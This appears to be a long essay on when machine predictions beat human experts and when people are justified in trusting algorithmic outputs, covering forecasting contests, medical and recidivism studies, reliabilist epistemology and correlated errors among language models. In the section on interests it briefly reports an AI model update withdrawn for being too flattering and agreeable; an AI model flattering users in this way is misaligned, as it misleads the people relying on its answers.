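Google DeepMind's model learned to forecast from records of past weather and past storms. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026), the meteorologist Michael Lowry compared it with the center's official forecasts for the season up to September 6. The model predicted the paths of storms better, by as much as 30 percent at five days ahead, and predicted their strength about as well. Part of one season contains few storms, so the exact margin may not last. The center's forecasters already use the model as one of their tools, and they would have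 predicted the paths better over those months by copying it.

Machines have had more trouble predicting political and economic events. In ForecastBench, a contest run by the Forecasting Research Institute, people and models answer questions whose answers nobody can yet look up. The institute uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. In October 2025, superforecasters, people chosen for their record of accurate forecasts, scored 0.081, and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. That is roughly the difference between always putting 72 percent on the right answer and always putting 68 percent on it. The institute projected that models would match the superforecasters around the end of 2026. GPT-4.5 is several generations old by now, so the superforecasters' lead may already be gone.

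### Where more data bought little

More data and computing power sometimes make very little difference. Matthew Salganik, Ian Lundberg and colleagues reported one such case in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). In their Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for American children and their families when the child was 15, including the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted and whether a parent had lost a job. The teams had data on 4,242 families, with up to 12,942 facts about each, collected from the child's birth to age nine.

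The organisers withheld some of the answers and scored the teams' predictions on R², which is 0 for predicting the average for everyone and 1 for perfect predictions. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple formula using four facts that a researcher had picked in advance did almost as well as the winners.

In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out why. Data on more families or a better model could reduce some of the error. But some of it came from things that no model, however large, could have recovered from the data, because they happened after the last survey or because no survey had asked about them. Other outcomes are more predictable. In 2024, Germans Savcisens and colleagues predicted early death better than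 existing methods did, using Danish national registers that record people's jobs, incomes and illnesses in great detail.

Courts face the same difficulty when they try to predict crime. Some American courts use a commercial score called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will offend again, and its makers can draw on 137 facts about each person. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid recruited people online who had no particular knowledge of criminal justice and gave them short descriptions of 1,000 Florida defendants, including age, sex and criminal record. Twenty people judged each defendant, and the majority was right 67 percent of the time, against 65 percent for COMPAS. A formula that used only two facts, age and number of previous convictions, also reached 67 percent.

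The recruits learned after each case whether they had been right, an advantage judges seldom have. Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) and got similar results under the same conditions. Without the feedback, or with more information about each defendant, people did worse than the algorithms. Dressel and Farid's result therefore supports the claim that COMPAS adds little to two simple facts more strongly than the claim that untrained people predict as well as formulas.

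### What the records leave out

Meehl also described a case where the expert should do better than a formula. The formula predicts with 90 percent confidence that a certain professor will go to the cinema on Friday night, but an observer knows that the professor has just broken a leg. Broken legs are too rare to have shown up in the data behind the formula, so the observer should ignore its prediction this time.

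Meehl worried that experts would find too many exceptions like the broken leg. Suppose a formula correctly predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema on 90 Fridays out of 100, and an observer overrules it on 20 of them. If the observer catches six of its ten mistakes, the other 14 overruled predictions were correct, and the total falls from 90 right to 82. With yes-or-no predictions, overruling helps only if the observer is right more than half the time when doing it. A broken leg is a good reason to overrule the formula because anyone can verify it and its effect on a trip to the cinema is plain, but a feeling that the professor seems tired probably isn't.

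The economist Friedrich Hayek saw this kind of knowledge throughout the economy. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) describes a shipper who makes a living by filling ships that would otherwise sail half empty, and an estate agent who knows of opportunities that will be gone next week. Hayek argued that a central planner could never have such knowledge, because statistics lump together things that differ in place and quality. His argument is weaker for shipping now that ships broadcast their positions and software matches cargoes to them. But this works only because someone decided to record those positions, and no one records everything an estate agent hears in conversation.

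The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". People recognise a face without being able to say how. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers into the fall, along a curve that depends on the angle of the lean and the speed. Few cyclists could state this rule, and stating it would not help anyone learn to ride.

Engineers can train a machine to perform a skill without putting the skill into words, if they have enough examples of it. Networks learned to recognise faces this way, from labelled photographs. Machines can therefore learn the kind of knowledge Polanyi described wherever people leave a record of using it, but they can't learn the kind Hayek described until someone collects it. A night nurse who notices that a patient is quieter than yesterday may be using both kinds.

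### Testing whether doctors know more than the score

If doctors have information that an algorithm lacks, their decisions should show it, even when the algorithm is more accurate overall. Alur and colleagues developed a test of this idea and applied it to doctors' decisions about whether to admit 3,617 patients who came to emergency rooms with bleeding in the gut. A standard formula, the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, adds up points for nine facts about a patient, including blood pressure and pulse. According to guidelines, patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home.

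On accuracy alone, the guideline rule looks better than the doctors. Doctors admitted 86 percent of the patients, though only about 42 percent of all patients turned out to need admission. They admitted 99 percent of those who needed it and made the right decision for about 55 percent of patients overall. The rule would have admitted 98 percent of those who needed it and been right for about 60 percent overall.

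The researchers then matched patients into 1,000 pairs, with both patients in each pair identical on all nine facts. No formula that uses only those facts can distinguish between the two patients in a pair. In 44 of the pairs, only one patient had a bad outcome and the doctors had admitted only one. They had admitted the patient who had the bad outcome in 42 of those 44 pairs, when guessing would have been right in about 22. The doctors evidently knew something that the nine facts left out. It may have been whether the patient took blood thinners, which the score leaves out and which may not be in the hospital's records.

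Urgent treatment in hospital counted as a bad outcome, and patients have to be in hospital to get it, so admission itself could have made the doctors look right. Alur and colleagues answer that a different specialist decided on the treatment, and that they also counted patients who went home and came back within 30 days. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The result also depends on the nine particular facts used in the score, and a hospital that added blood thinners to them would take away some of the doctors' advantage.

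Exact matches are rare in richer data such as X-rays. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, therefore group patients who look alike to every formula in some chosen family. Let X be the recorded data and Y the outcome. A group S is α-indistinguishable if, for every formula f in the family,

|Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α

Among patients in the same group, every formula has at most a negligible relation to what happens next. In the emergency-room data, more than 5,000 combinations of patient characteristics fell into seven such groups.

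If a doctor's predictions still vary with the outcome inside a group, they contain information that the formulas miss. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) prove in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* that using these predictions lowers the average squared error, compared with any formula in the family, by at least four times the square of the covariance between prediction and outcome, minus 2α. Suppose half the patients in a group are ill and the doctor is right about 80 percent of both the ill and the healthy. Without the doctor, the best guess is 50 percent for everyone, with an error of 0.25. With the doctor, the best guess is 80 or 20 percent, with an error of 0.16. The covariance is 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15, and four times its square is 0.09, which equals the reduction in error.

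On chest X-rays of patients with a possible collapsed lung, doctors did no better than the algorithms on average, but their judgment improved the predictions for nearly 30 percent of patients. In principle, hospitals can identify these patients in advance.

Better predictions don't always lead to better decisions. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) point out in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* that a doctor's extra knowledge is useful only if it changes what someone does. Suppose that missing an illness is five times as bad as treating a healthy person. Doctors should then treat anyone whose chance of illness is above one in six, or about 17 percent. If the model's estimate is 60 percent and a radiologist's opinion lowers it to 30, the prediction may be much better, but the patient gets treated either way. If both mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 50 percent and the same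 opinion would change the decision.

The test used 500 chest X-rays, five radiologists and five conditions, giving 25 combinations of reader and condition. When a false alarm and a missed illness counted equally, the cases where a radiologist's opinion improved the prediction tended to be those where it was also useful for the decision. When a false alarm counted five times as much as a missed illness, the radiologist's opinion had any estimated value for decisions in only seven of the 25 combinations. Even among the cases where radiologist and model disagreed most, the opinion had no estimated value in 97.4 percent.

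These radiologists saw only the image, and the researchers treated the majority view of the other four readers as the truth, so the experiment could not measure what a doctor learns by examining a patient. It does show that it matters how harmful each kind of error is, which is also true in the emergency room. The doctors there could tell apart patients who looked identical, but the value of that depends on how bad it is to send the wrong person home.

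### Is human theory-building different in kind?

The human advantage described so far comes from information that nobody has recorded. Felin and Holweg make a much stronger claim in *Theory Is All You Need* (2024). They argue that AI predicts from past data and so imitates, whereas people form theories about causes and can use them to produce something new. They reject the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's advice to replace people with algorithms whenever possible.

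Felin and Holweg's central idea is the "data-belief asymmetry", in which someone holds a belief that the existing data don't support and sets out to create data that would. Their main example is flight. Around 1900, the record of crashes and failed machines gave little reason to think people would soon fly. The Wright brothers had a theory of what was missing, split the problem into lift, propulsion and steering, and ran experiments on each. Felin and Holweg argue that a system that only extrapolated from the record would have predicted failure.

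This is a fair description of a model trained only to continue text, but results from 2026 are hard to reconcile with the general claim. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic each released an AI-found refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. Researchers had built a large body of theory on it, and a system that could only imitate its training text would have repeated the assumption. AI has also contributed to experiments. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models had designed new proteins by reasoning and writing code, with some help from specialised models. About 11 percent of the designs attached to their targets in laboratory tests.

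People did frame the hypothesis and build the laboratory, as Felin and Holweg could reply, but that credits people with choosing problems and doing physical work, not with a kind of reasoning that machines lack. Their comparison of how people and machines learn language is more convincing. By their figures, a child hears about 36.5 million words in its first five years, while a large model trains on trillions. The child also learns by seeing, touching and moving, but no developer has yet produced a fluent model from so little text.

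## When may a person believe an output that no one can trace?

Forecasters at the hurricane center cannot follow the model's calculations, but they can compare its forecasts with where the storms went. Most people who receive an output from a machine don't have its track record in front of them. Philosophers have two main accounts of when these people would be justified in believing the output. One requires that they can see how the system reached it, and the other that the system is reliable, whether or not anyone can see how it works.

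### Two accounts of justification

*Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) illustrates both accounts with a case from the Covid-19 pandemic. Researchers used BenevolentAI, a system that combines biomedical papers with data from the drug industry, to search for existing drugs that might treat the disease. They identified baricitinib, an arthritis drug.

On the *transparency view*, a person is justified in believing an output if someone has shown, directly or indirectly, how the algorithm reached it, and the person has reason to think the algorithm really reached it that way. BenevolentAI stores its information in a knowledge graph, a network of links between drugs, genes and diseases. The researchers could see from the graph that baricitinib acts on a protein that helps the virus enter cells and on two proteins involved in immune signalling, while several rival drugs act only on the first protein.

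On the other account, *computational reliabilism*, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithmic system produced it. A reliable system gives true outputs most of the time. Durán adds that people must have designed, coded and maintained the system in line with recognised marks of good work, called reliability indicators.

Nobody can meet the transparency view's standard for a network with a trillion parameters, so the view would leave most beliefs based on such models unjustified. Meeting the standard also isn't always enough, since the bank's one-parameter model is completely transparent but would still misprice a house without a roof.

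### Goldman's espresso machine

Computational reliabilism is a version of *process reliabilism*, which the American philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979. Goldman held that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. Seeing something nearby in daylight is reliable in this sense, unlike wishful thinking. The believer doesn't need to know that the process is reliable, which makes the theory externalist.

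Goldman later compared a reliable process to a reliable espresso machine. A good cup is just as good when a bad machine makes it by luck, but if the machine is reliable, tomorrow's cup will probably be good too.

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) apply this idea to computer simulations. They accept Humphreys's point that no human can survey every step of a simulation, but argue that scientists are still justified in believing its results if the simulation is reliable.

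Durán and Formanek also changed Goldman's theory to require researchers who rely on a method to give reasons for thinking it reliable. They did so because scientists spend a great deal of effort showing that their methods work, and Goldman's theory gives them no reason to. For example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated may begin by scattering households at random. If the random-number generator is faulty, nobody should trust the results, however good the rest of the program is. Researchers need reasons to trust the generator too, and reasons to trust whatever evidence supports it. Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain ends.

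With this change, the theory is less externalist than it looks. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) calls it a hybrid, because the reasons lie mostly outside the algorithm but someone must still be able to state them. The dispute with the transparency view is then largely about whether the reasons that count are facts about the calculation or facts about the system's performance and the people who built it.

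### Three types of reliability indicator

Durán and Formanek listed four sources of reliability for simulations: tests of the program against its equations and against the world, comparison with other models, the program's record of success and failure, and expert knowledge. Durán's 2026 account covers algorithms in general and sorts the indicators of reliability into three types.

*Technical performance* covers accuracy, error rates, data handling and testing. Developers of a program that predicts the course of a disease can compare its predictions with the records of earlier patients who had the same form of the disease. Failures provide evidence too. The Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine, gave patients overdoses because its software was faulty. Its makers had not tested the software enough, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup mechanism to stop an overdose.

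*Scientific practice* concerns how well the system draws on the concepts and theories of its field. BenevolentAI's graph includes what biologists know about genes and about how drugs act. Durán imagines a twin system, built without this knowledge, that recommends the same drug after finding patterns in data. Researchers would have less justification for believing the twin's recommendation, at least until clinical trials confirmed it.

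The third type, the *social construction of reliability*, is scrutiny by a wider community. After the baricitinib result, another researcher warned that the drug could weaken patients' defences against other viruses, such as herpes. The original team accepted limits on when to rely on the system, and further laboratory tests supported the drug. The name is unfortunate, since a community can't make a system reliable by agreeing that it is. Debate helps by exposing errors that the developers missed.

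### A face classifier with high accuracy

Durán's test case is a classifier that Wu and Zhang built to sort photographs of faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal". *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (Wu and Zhang, 2016) presents the study together with a reply to their critics. They collected ID photographs of 1,856 Chinese men, of whom 730 were convicted criminals or wanted suspects. Their best model, a neural network, classified 89.5 percent of the photographs correctly, whereas always answering "non-criminal" would have been right for 61 percent. Its AUC was 0.954, which Durán misreads as an accuracy of about 95 percent.

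Wu and Zhang then labelled the same photographs at random and repeated the experiment. Average accuracy fell to 48 percent, about the same as guessing. They concluded that the original result did not come from overfitting, which happens when a model memorises accidents of its training data. The control suggests that the two sets of photographs really differed, but it can't show that the difference had anything to do with crime.

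Police authorities supplied or published the criminals' photographs, while most of the others came from the websites of organisations such as law firms and estate agents, which have an interest in showing pleasant faces. Wu and Zhang cropped out the clothing and background. They also added visual noise to hide traces of particular cameras, and the network still reached 77 percent at the highest noise level. But they conceded that they had not controlled for social class or slight differences in expression. Some critics saw hints of a smile in the composite faces of non-criminals. Wu and Zhang had also found that the angle between the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth was smaller in the criminals' photographs, as one would expect if the non-criminals were smiling slightly.

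In *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020) showed how easily a classifier can score well just because its photographs come from different sources. They trained a simple classifier that separated police mugshots from photographs in a public research collection with 95.86 percent accuracy. When they ran it on a third collection, in which they expected almost nobody to have a conviction, it labelled 63 percent of the people criminals.

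On Durán's account, Wu and Zhang had one good technical indicator and nothing from the scientific study of crime, so they were not justified in believing that any particular man was a criminal. Durán also argues that transparency would not have helped, because the features that produced a label can't show that the label is correct. That reason is sound, but transparency can still undermine a belief that it can't justify. If researchers learned that the network relied on the shape of the mouth, they would have a strong reason to stop believing its labels.

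### What a positive result is worth

Suppose a medical test has none of these flaws. Its sensitivity is 95 percent, meaning that it gives a positive result for 95 percent of people who have a condition. Its specificity is also 95 percent, so it gives a negative result for 95 percent of those who don't. If 1 percent of people have the condition, a clinic that tests 10,000 people can expect these results:

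| | Have the condition | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Negative result | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 positive results are correct, or about 16 percent. The same calculation in probabilities is

0.95 × 0.01 ÷ (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.16

Although the test is right 95 percent of the time overall, most of its positive results are wrong. Healthy people so outnumber sick people that even a small error rate among the healthy produces most of the positives. Ignoring this is called the base-rate fallacy. Wu and Zhang made the same point in their defence. Their network labelled 89 percent of criminals and 7 percent of other men as criminals, and they put the crime rate in China at 0.36 percent. By their calculation, a man whom the network labelled a criminal would have had a 4.39 percent chance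 of being one.

This looks like a serious problem for reliabilism, because a test that is right 95 percent of the time seems to be a reliable process, yet most of its positive results are false. But a reliabilist can reply that "believing the test" covers two processes, believing its negative results and believing its positive ones. The first leads to a true belief 99.95 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for the second, so only the first is reliable. The reply works, but it means that people can't use a developer's single accuracy figure to decide whether to believe a particular result.

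A positive result can still be useful evidence. If a second test is equally accurate and its mistakes are independent of the first test's, two positive results raise the probability to about 78 percent. Running the same program again on the same data would not have this effect, because the program would probably repeat any mistake it made.

### Reliable over which cases?

Results can be grouped in many ways besides positive and negative. Each output belongs to many groups at once, and the system may have a different success rate in each. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing the right group the reference-class problem. It is closely related to the generality problem in epistemology, which is how to decide which general process produced a particular belief.

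*Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?* (Buijsman 2023) describes programs that classify people's gender from photographs. The programs were right for about 99 percent of white men but only 65.3 percent of the group for which they did worst. An average over everyone would be too low for white men and too high for the other group.

Judging a model's reliability over every possible input would be even worse. Buijsman cites an image-recognition model that identified vehicles perfectly in their usual positions but failed in 97 percent of possible poses, and mistook a motor scooter doing a wheelie for a parachute. Almost every trained model fails on most possible inputs, so by this standard nobody could get a justified belief from one. Buijsman rejects that conclusion because many models work well on the inputs they actually receive.

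Buijsman therefore limits the range to cases with inputs and beliefs similar to the actual ones, including cases where the system should have produced such a belief but didn't. For the belief "this person has the condition", the relevant cases in the medical example are the 590 people with positive results and the five whose condition the test missed. The test was right about 95 of those 595 people, which again gives 16 percent. The proposal also has a sensible result for the gender classifier, since a user can be justified in believing its output for a white man's face but not for a face from the group it handles worst.

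A system's success rate depends on which inputs are counted as similar to the one at hand. If the range is too wide, it includes cases that have little to do with that input. If it includes only a single photograph, the success rate can only be 0 or 100 percent. Buijsman recommends a range that is reasonably large but not too large, which is good advice but doesn't specify exactly which inputs to include.

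The choice affects what people should do when they disagree with a machine. A reliabilist might tell a hospital to follow whichever is more reliable, the doctor or the model. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) objects that the answer can depend on the range of cases compared. A model might be better on average while the doctor is better with elderly patients, or with one rare form of a disease. The hospital then needs a reason to prefer one comparison over the others, and computational reliabilism does not supply one.

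General-purpose models make the problem harder, because people use them for tasks that nobody listed in advance. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) concludes that developers can't foresee or track every way such systems may be unreliable. A lawyer can use a model's high score on a set of legal questions to help judge its answers to similar questions, but the score may be little help in judging its summary of a contract.

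### When the world changes after training

Even a well-chosen range can go out of date. Before the pandemic, some retailers' programs accurately predicted which products people would order. In 2020 people suddenly wanted face masks and hand gel, and the predictions became badly wrong. Fraud-detection programs had learned to treat a sudden purchase of garden equipment as suspicious, but during the pandemic many honest customers began buying it.

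A model can also fail when scientists use it to study conditions that haven't occurred yet. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* (Buijsman and Durán, 2024) discusses a network that stands in for part of a climate model. The network was accurate on its test data but failed when sea-surface temperatures rose more than 4 kelvin, beyond the range in its training data. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, avoids much of this difficulty because its training examples cover nearly all the basic structures that occur, so a new protein is seldom very different from them.

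A reliabilist can make the claim conditional. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, considers a face-recognition program that works well until people start wearing surgical masks. The program remains reliable for uncovered faces, so its users should track whether faces are covered and suspend their trust when they are. This answers the objection when users can recognise the change, as they can with masks. Changes in shoppers' habits are harder to see, and the program's errors may be the first sign of them. Users then need to keep checking outputs against the world, which takes time and leaves some people relying on the system after it has stopped being reliable.

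### When there is nothing to score against

Some outputs can't yet be compared with the truth, such as a forecast of the sea level in 2100. Researchers may instead compare models that work in different ways. Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one that follows individual people and another that divides the population into cells on a map. If the models agree, the result is less likely to come from a quirk of either. But the two Italian simulations started from the same initial conditions, so an error in those conditions could make both wrong.

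In other cases there may be no truth to find. Bowyer and colleagues imagine five photographs of one man: before he has thought of crime, after he decides to commit one, after he commits it, in prison, and after his release. Labelling all five "criminal" assumes that some people are born criminals and that their faces show it. Changing the label partway through assumes that a decision, an act or a verdict alters the face. Laws also differ, so smoking marijuana may be illegal on one side of a state border and legal on the other. Accuracy on such labels measures agreement with police and court records. Wu and Zhang later called it "a serious oversight" to have treated convictions as the truth.

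Reliabilists can answer this case well. If there is no fact for an output to match, no process can reliably find it, so nobody is justified in believing the output. Knowledge of the field helps people notice that there is no such fact when the accuracy figure doesn't show it.

Many labels fall in between because they depend partly on a choice of definition. A program might count people as healthy if their measurements are within a normal range, while some communities regard anyone who has had a blood transfusion as unhealthy. The program can apply the first definition reliably, but its score is not evidence that this definition is the right one for a particular patient.

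### Higher stakes and rare disasters

How reliable a system has to be depends partly on what happens when it is wrong. Philosophers use the term "inductive risk" for the chance of accepting a false claim and the harm that follows. Sullivan (2022), in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, argues that greater inductive risk calls for higher standards in testing a model against the world and more transparency about the inferences it makes. A cancer diagnosis would need stronger support than a film recommendation, even if the models behind them were equally accurate.

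The lower the error rate that testers want to demonstrate, the more test cases they need. If a system makes no mistakes in *n* independent test cases, they can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. They therefore need about 300 cases without a mistake to show that it errs less than once in 100 cases, and about 30,000 to show that it errs less than once in 10,000. The test cases must also resemble the ones the system will handle in use. Testers may never have enough cases of rare and dangerous situations, which is one reason to also want information about how the system works.

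Humphreys also favoured a form of reliabilism, but he thought that even an excellent success rate could fail to justify trust. As Durán recounts, Humphreys argued in 2020 that a single terrible mistake can be reason enough to stop calling a system reliable, though it barely changes the average. For example, the engineers of the European rocket Ariane 5 reused guidance software that had worked on Ariane 4, but the new rocket's horizontal speed produced a number too large for the space the software had reserved for it. The rocket broke up about 37 seconds after launch.

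Durán replies by separating random errors from systematic ones. If a program makes a terrible mistake once and doesn't repeat it under similar conditions, its users may have had bad luck, and they can still consider it reliable. If the mistake recurs, something is wrong with the system or with the evidence for its reliability. A monitoring system flagged one American patient as a drug abuser because it had counted her pets' prescriptions as hers. Nobody had checked for that possibility, so an indicator of reliability was missing.

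This reply is more useful for explaining a failure than for avoiding one. As Durán acknowledges, nobody can relaunch a destroyed rocket under the same conditions. It is also easier to see that an indicator was missing after the harm has occurred. Even a random error may be a good reason to stop using a system if another would be intolerable. Humphreys's objection is therefore still serious wherever a single mistake can do great damage.

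### How much can people leave unopened?

Critics also doubt that reliability indicators alone can justify believing an output. Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, argues that judging whether a system is reliable requires examining some of its internal features. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (2026), which defends a different reliabilist theory, finds that computational reliabilism explains too little about how its indicators make a system reliable. Buijsman and Durán themselves concede that the theory doesn't specify how the indicators fit together, or over what range of cases they support trust. Two careful people could therefore examine the same indicators and reach opposite conclusions.

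Reliabilists can answer with a weaker claim. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) presents a version in which a system's reliability gives people defeasible reasons, which later evidence can overturn, to use its output in deciding what to do or in thinking further. On this view, a reliable system's output may deserve some weight without deserving full belief, which is how a careful doctor would treat a model's diagnosis.

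Schmidt and Blatt think the theory should also pay more attention to the person reading the output. They discuss a rescue robot that maps radiation for police officers. The map is designed to show radiation from solid objects, so it may miss contamination in another form. A trained officer knows this and treats an apparently clean room with caution, while an untrained one may walk in. The robot's output is the same in both cases, but only the trained officer forms beliefs about the room reliably.

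Few officers could test the robot themselves, and few patients could check a diagnostic model. Schmidt and Blatt therefore want independent certifiers to assess both the machine and the training of its users. The certifiers would not need to trace every calculation, but developers would have to describe to them the system's main parts, important design choices and expected problems. An officer without this information could still be justified in believing the map if there is good reason to trust the certifier.

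## Is relying on a machine like trusting an expert?

A police officer who trusts a certified radiation map relies on reasons that somebody else has. People do this for most of what they believe. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) lists beliefs he holds without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his stalling car needs its carburettor rebuilt. He could imagine getting the evidence for any one of them, but life is too short to get it for them all.

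Hardwig argues that such beliefs can still be rational. A layperson has good reasons to believe something if they have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe it, even if they could never carry out the expert's inquiry or understand its results. Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself, because people who always did so would end up with crude and untested beliefs. Laypeople may still refuse to defer if they suspect that an expert is lying, has a stake in the answer or is covering for colleagues. These suspicions matter less to other experts, who can test the argument itself.

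Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, who went through more than two million pictures to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number.

Hardwig adds that a sound chain of appeals to authority has to end with someone who has the evidence. On the physics team, somebody could presumably explain each number. When a hurricane forecaster relies on DeepMind's model, nobody in the chain can give the reasons for tonight's forecast. The forecaster has good reasons to believe that the model is usually right, but those aren't reasons to believe that anyone has worked out this forecast and can defend it. So Hardwig's account of trust in experts can't be applied to machines without changes.

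### Arguments, credentials and interests

Hardwig thought that laypeople should usually suspend belief when the best experts disagree. Goldman is more hopeful. His *Experts* (2001) lists five kinds of evidence that could help a novice choose between two experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other appraisals, signs of interest or bias, and track records. Each kind has a different value when the "expert" is an AI system.

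A reader who can follow a whole argument doesn't need to trust its source, but much of an expert's argument consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, which a novice can't check. When two experts disagree, the novice can still notice that one answers every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman counts this as weak evidence of expertise, but warns that a quick, smooth reply may only show practice in debating. A smooth reply from a language model is even weaker evidence, since the model can defend either side of a medical dispute equally fluently. The novice does better to check what anyone can check, such as whether a court case the model cites exists.

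Goldman treats credentials as a record of other experts' agreement. A medical examination tests only a sample of what a doctor needs to know, but people who pass usually have the untested abilities too. A model can pass the same examination and then fail at something any doctor could do. A model may also be graded by another model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used one model's answers as the key for grading others. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the one that supplied the key, because mistakes they shared with it were marked correct. The effect was often larger for models from the same company as the one that supplied the key.

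Goldman illustrates how interests matter with a comparison of cancer drug studies. Of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations, 38 percent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. The developer of a language model also has a financial interest, because it profits from pleasing users. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering and agreeable. Laypeople can easily find out who sells a system, but not how the seller's interests have affected a particular answer.

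### Track records

Goldman thinks that track records may be a novice's best evidence about which experts to trust. To judge a track record, a novice has to know which of the expert's answers were right. Goldman argues that this is possible because a statement that only experts can assess at one time can be easy for anyone to check later. Only an astronomer can say today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day can look up and see. Similarly, someone who knows nothing about air conditioning can see whether a repair worked.

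A model's track record can be easier to check than a person's. A juror has no chance to investigate an expert witness's past, but a tester can give a model thousands of questions with known answers in an afternoon. As with other indicators of reliability, the results support trust only in similar cases, and they apply only to the version tested. Goldman says novices can extend their trust from proven experts to the people those experts trained, who probably learned the same methods. Extending trust from one version of a model to the next is riskier, because an update that improves most answers can make others worse.

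Some of a model's answers are never tested. If a model predicts that a contract clause would hold up in court and nobody ever sues, the user doesn't find out whether the prediction was right.

### What agreement is worth

A user who can't check an answer may ask several systems. Suppose three systems each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 90 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong together in 0.1 percent of cases (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), and a unanimous answer is right about 99.9 percent of the time. If they share every error, they always agree, and their unanimous answer is right only 90 percent of the time.

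Goldman makes the same point with a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru, yet counting followers adds nothing to the case for the guru's opinions. If X already believes a claim H, then Y's agreement is further evidence for H only if

P(Y believes H | X believes H and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H and H is false)

The odds in favour of H are multiplied by the ratio of the two probabilities. For two of the systems in the example, this ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9 if their errors are independent and 1 if they share every error. Y's agreement can be worthless even if Y copies X imperfectly, as when a follower repeats 80 percent of the guru's true opinions and 80 percent of the false ones.

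### How far models' errors coincide

Language models are somewhat like followers of the same guru, because their developers train them on much of the same text. Kim and colleagues examined the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random choices. One pair from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, matched more than 99 percent of the time. More accurate models tended to share more of their errors. Some overlap is natural, since a tempting wrong option can mislead people too, but whatever the cause, shared errors make agreement between models weaker evidence that an answer is right.

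Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. With *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *φ*, the number of independent votes they are worth is

*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

When all nine models gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent if their errors had been independent. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the truth, so some answers counted as errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But even on sentences where at least 80 of the 100 people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes. By a rougher estimate, ten people would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8.

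Asking several models can still help. In the same experiment, the majority answer was right 72 percent of the time, compared with about 67.5 percent for the average model. When the models disagreed at all, the majority answer was right only 63 percent of the time. A user can therefore treat disagreement as a reason to doubt the answer, though agreement is only weak evidence that it is right.

Choosing systems from different companies helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two models both accept a false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the joint rate is

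*p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + *ρ*√(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>))

If two models each accept 10 percent of false claims, the share that both accept is 1 percent plus 9 percent times *ρ*, the correlation between their errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models, using simple classifiers called probes to read a verdict from each model's internal activity. With one type of probe, the correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. In the 10 percent example, that difference would lower the joint rate only from 4.2 to 3.3 percent. In the tests, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the joint rate from 9.8 to 8.9 percent with this type of probe but raised it from 8.4 to 8.9 percent with another. A more accurate second model may be a better choice than one from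 a different company.

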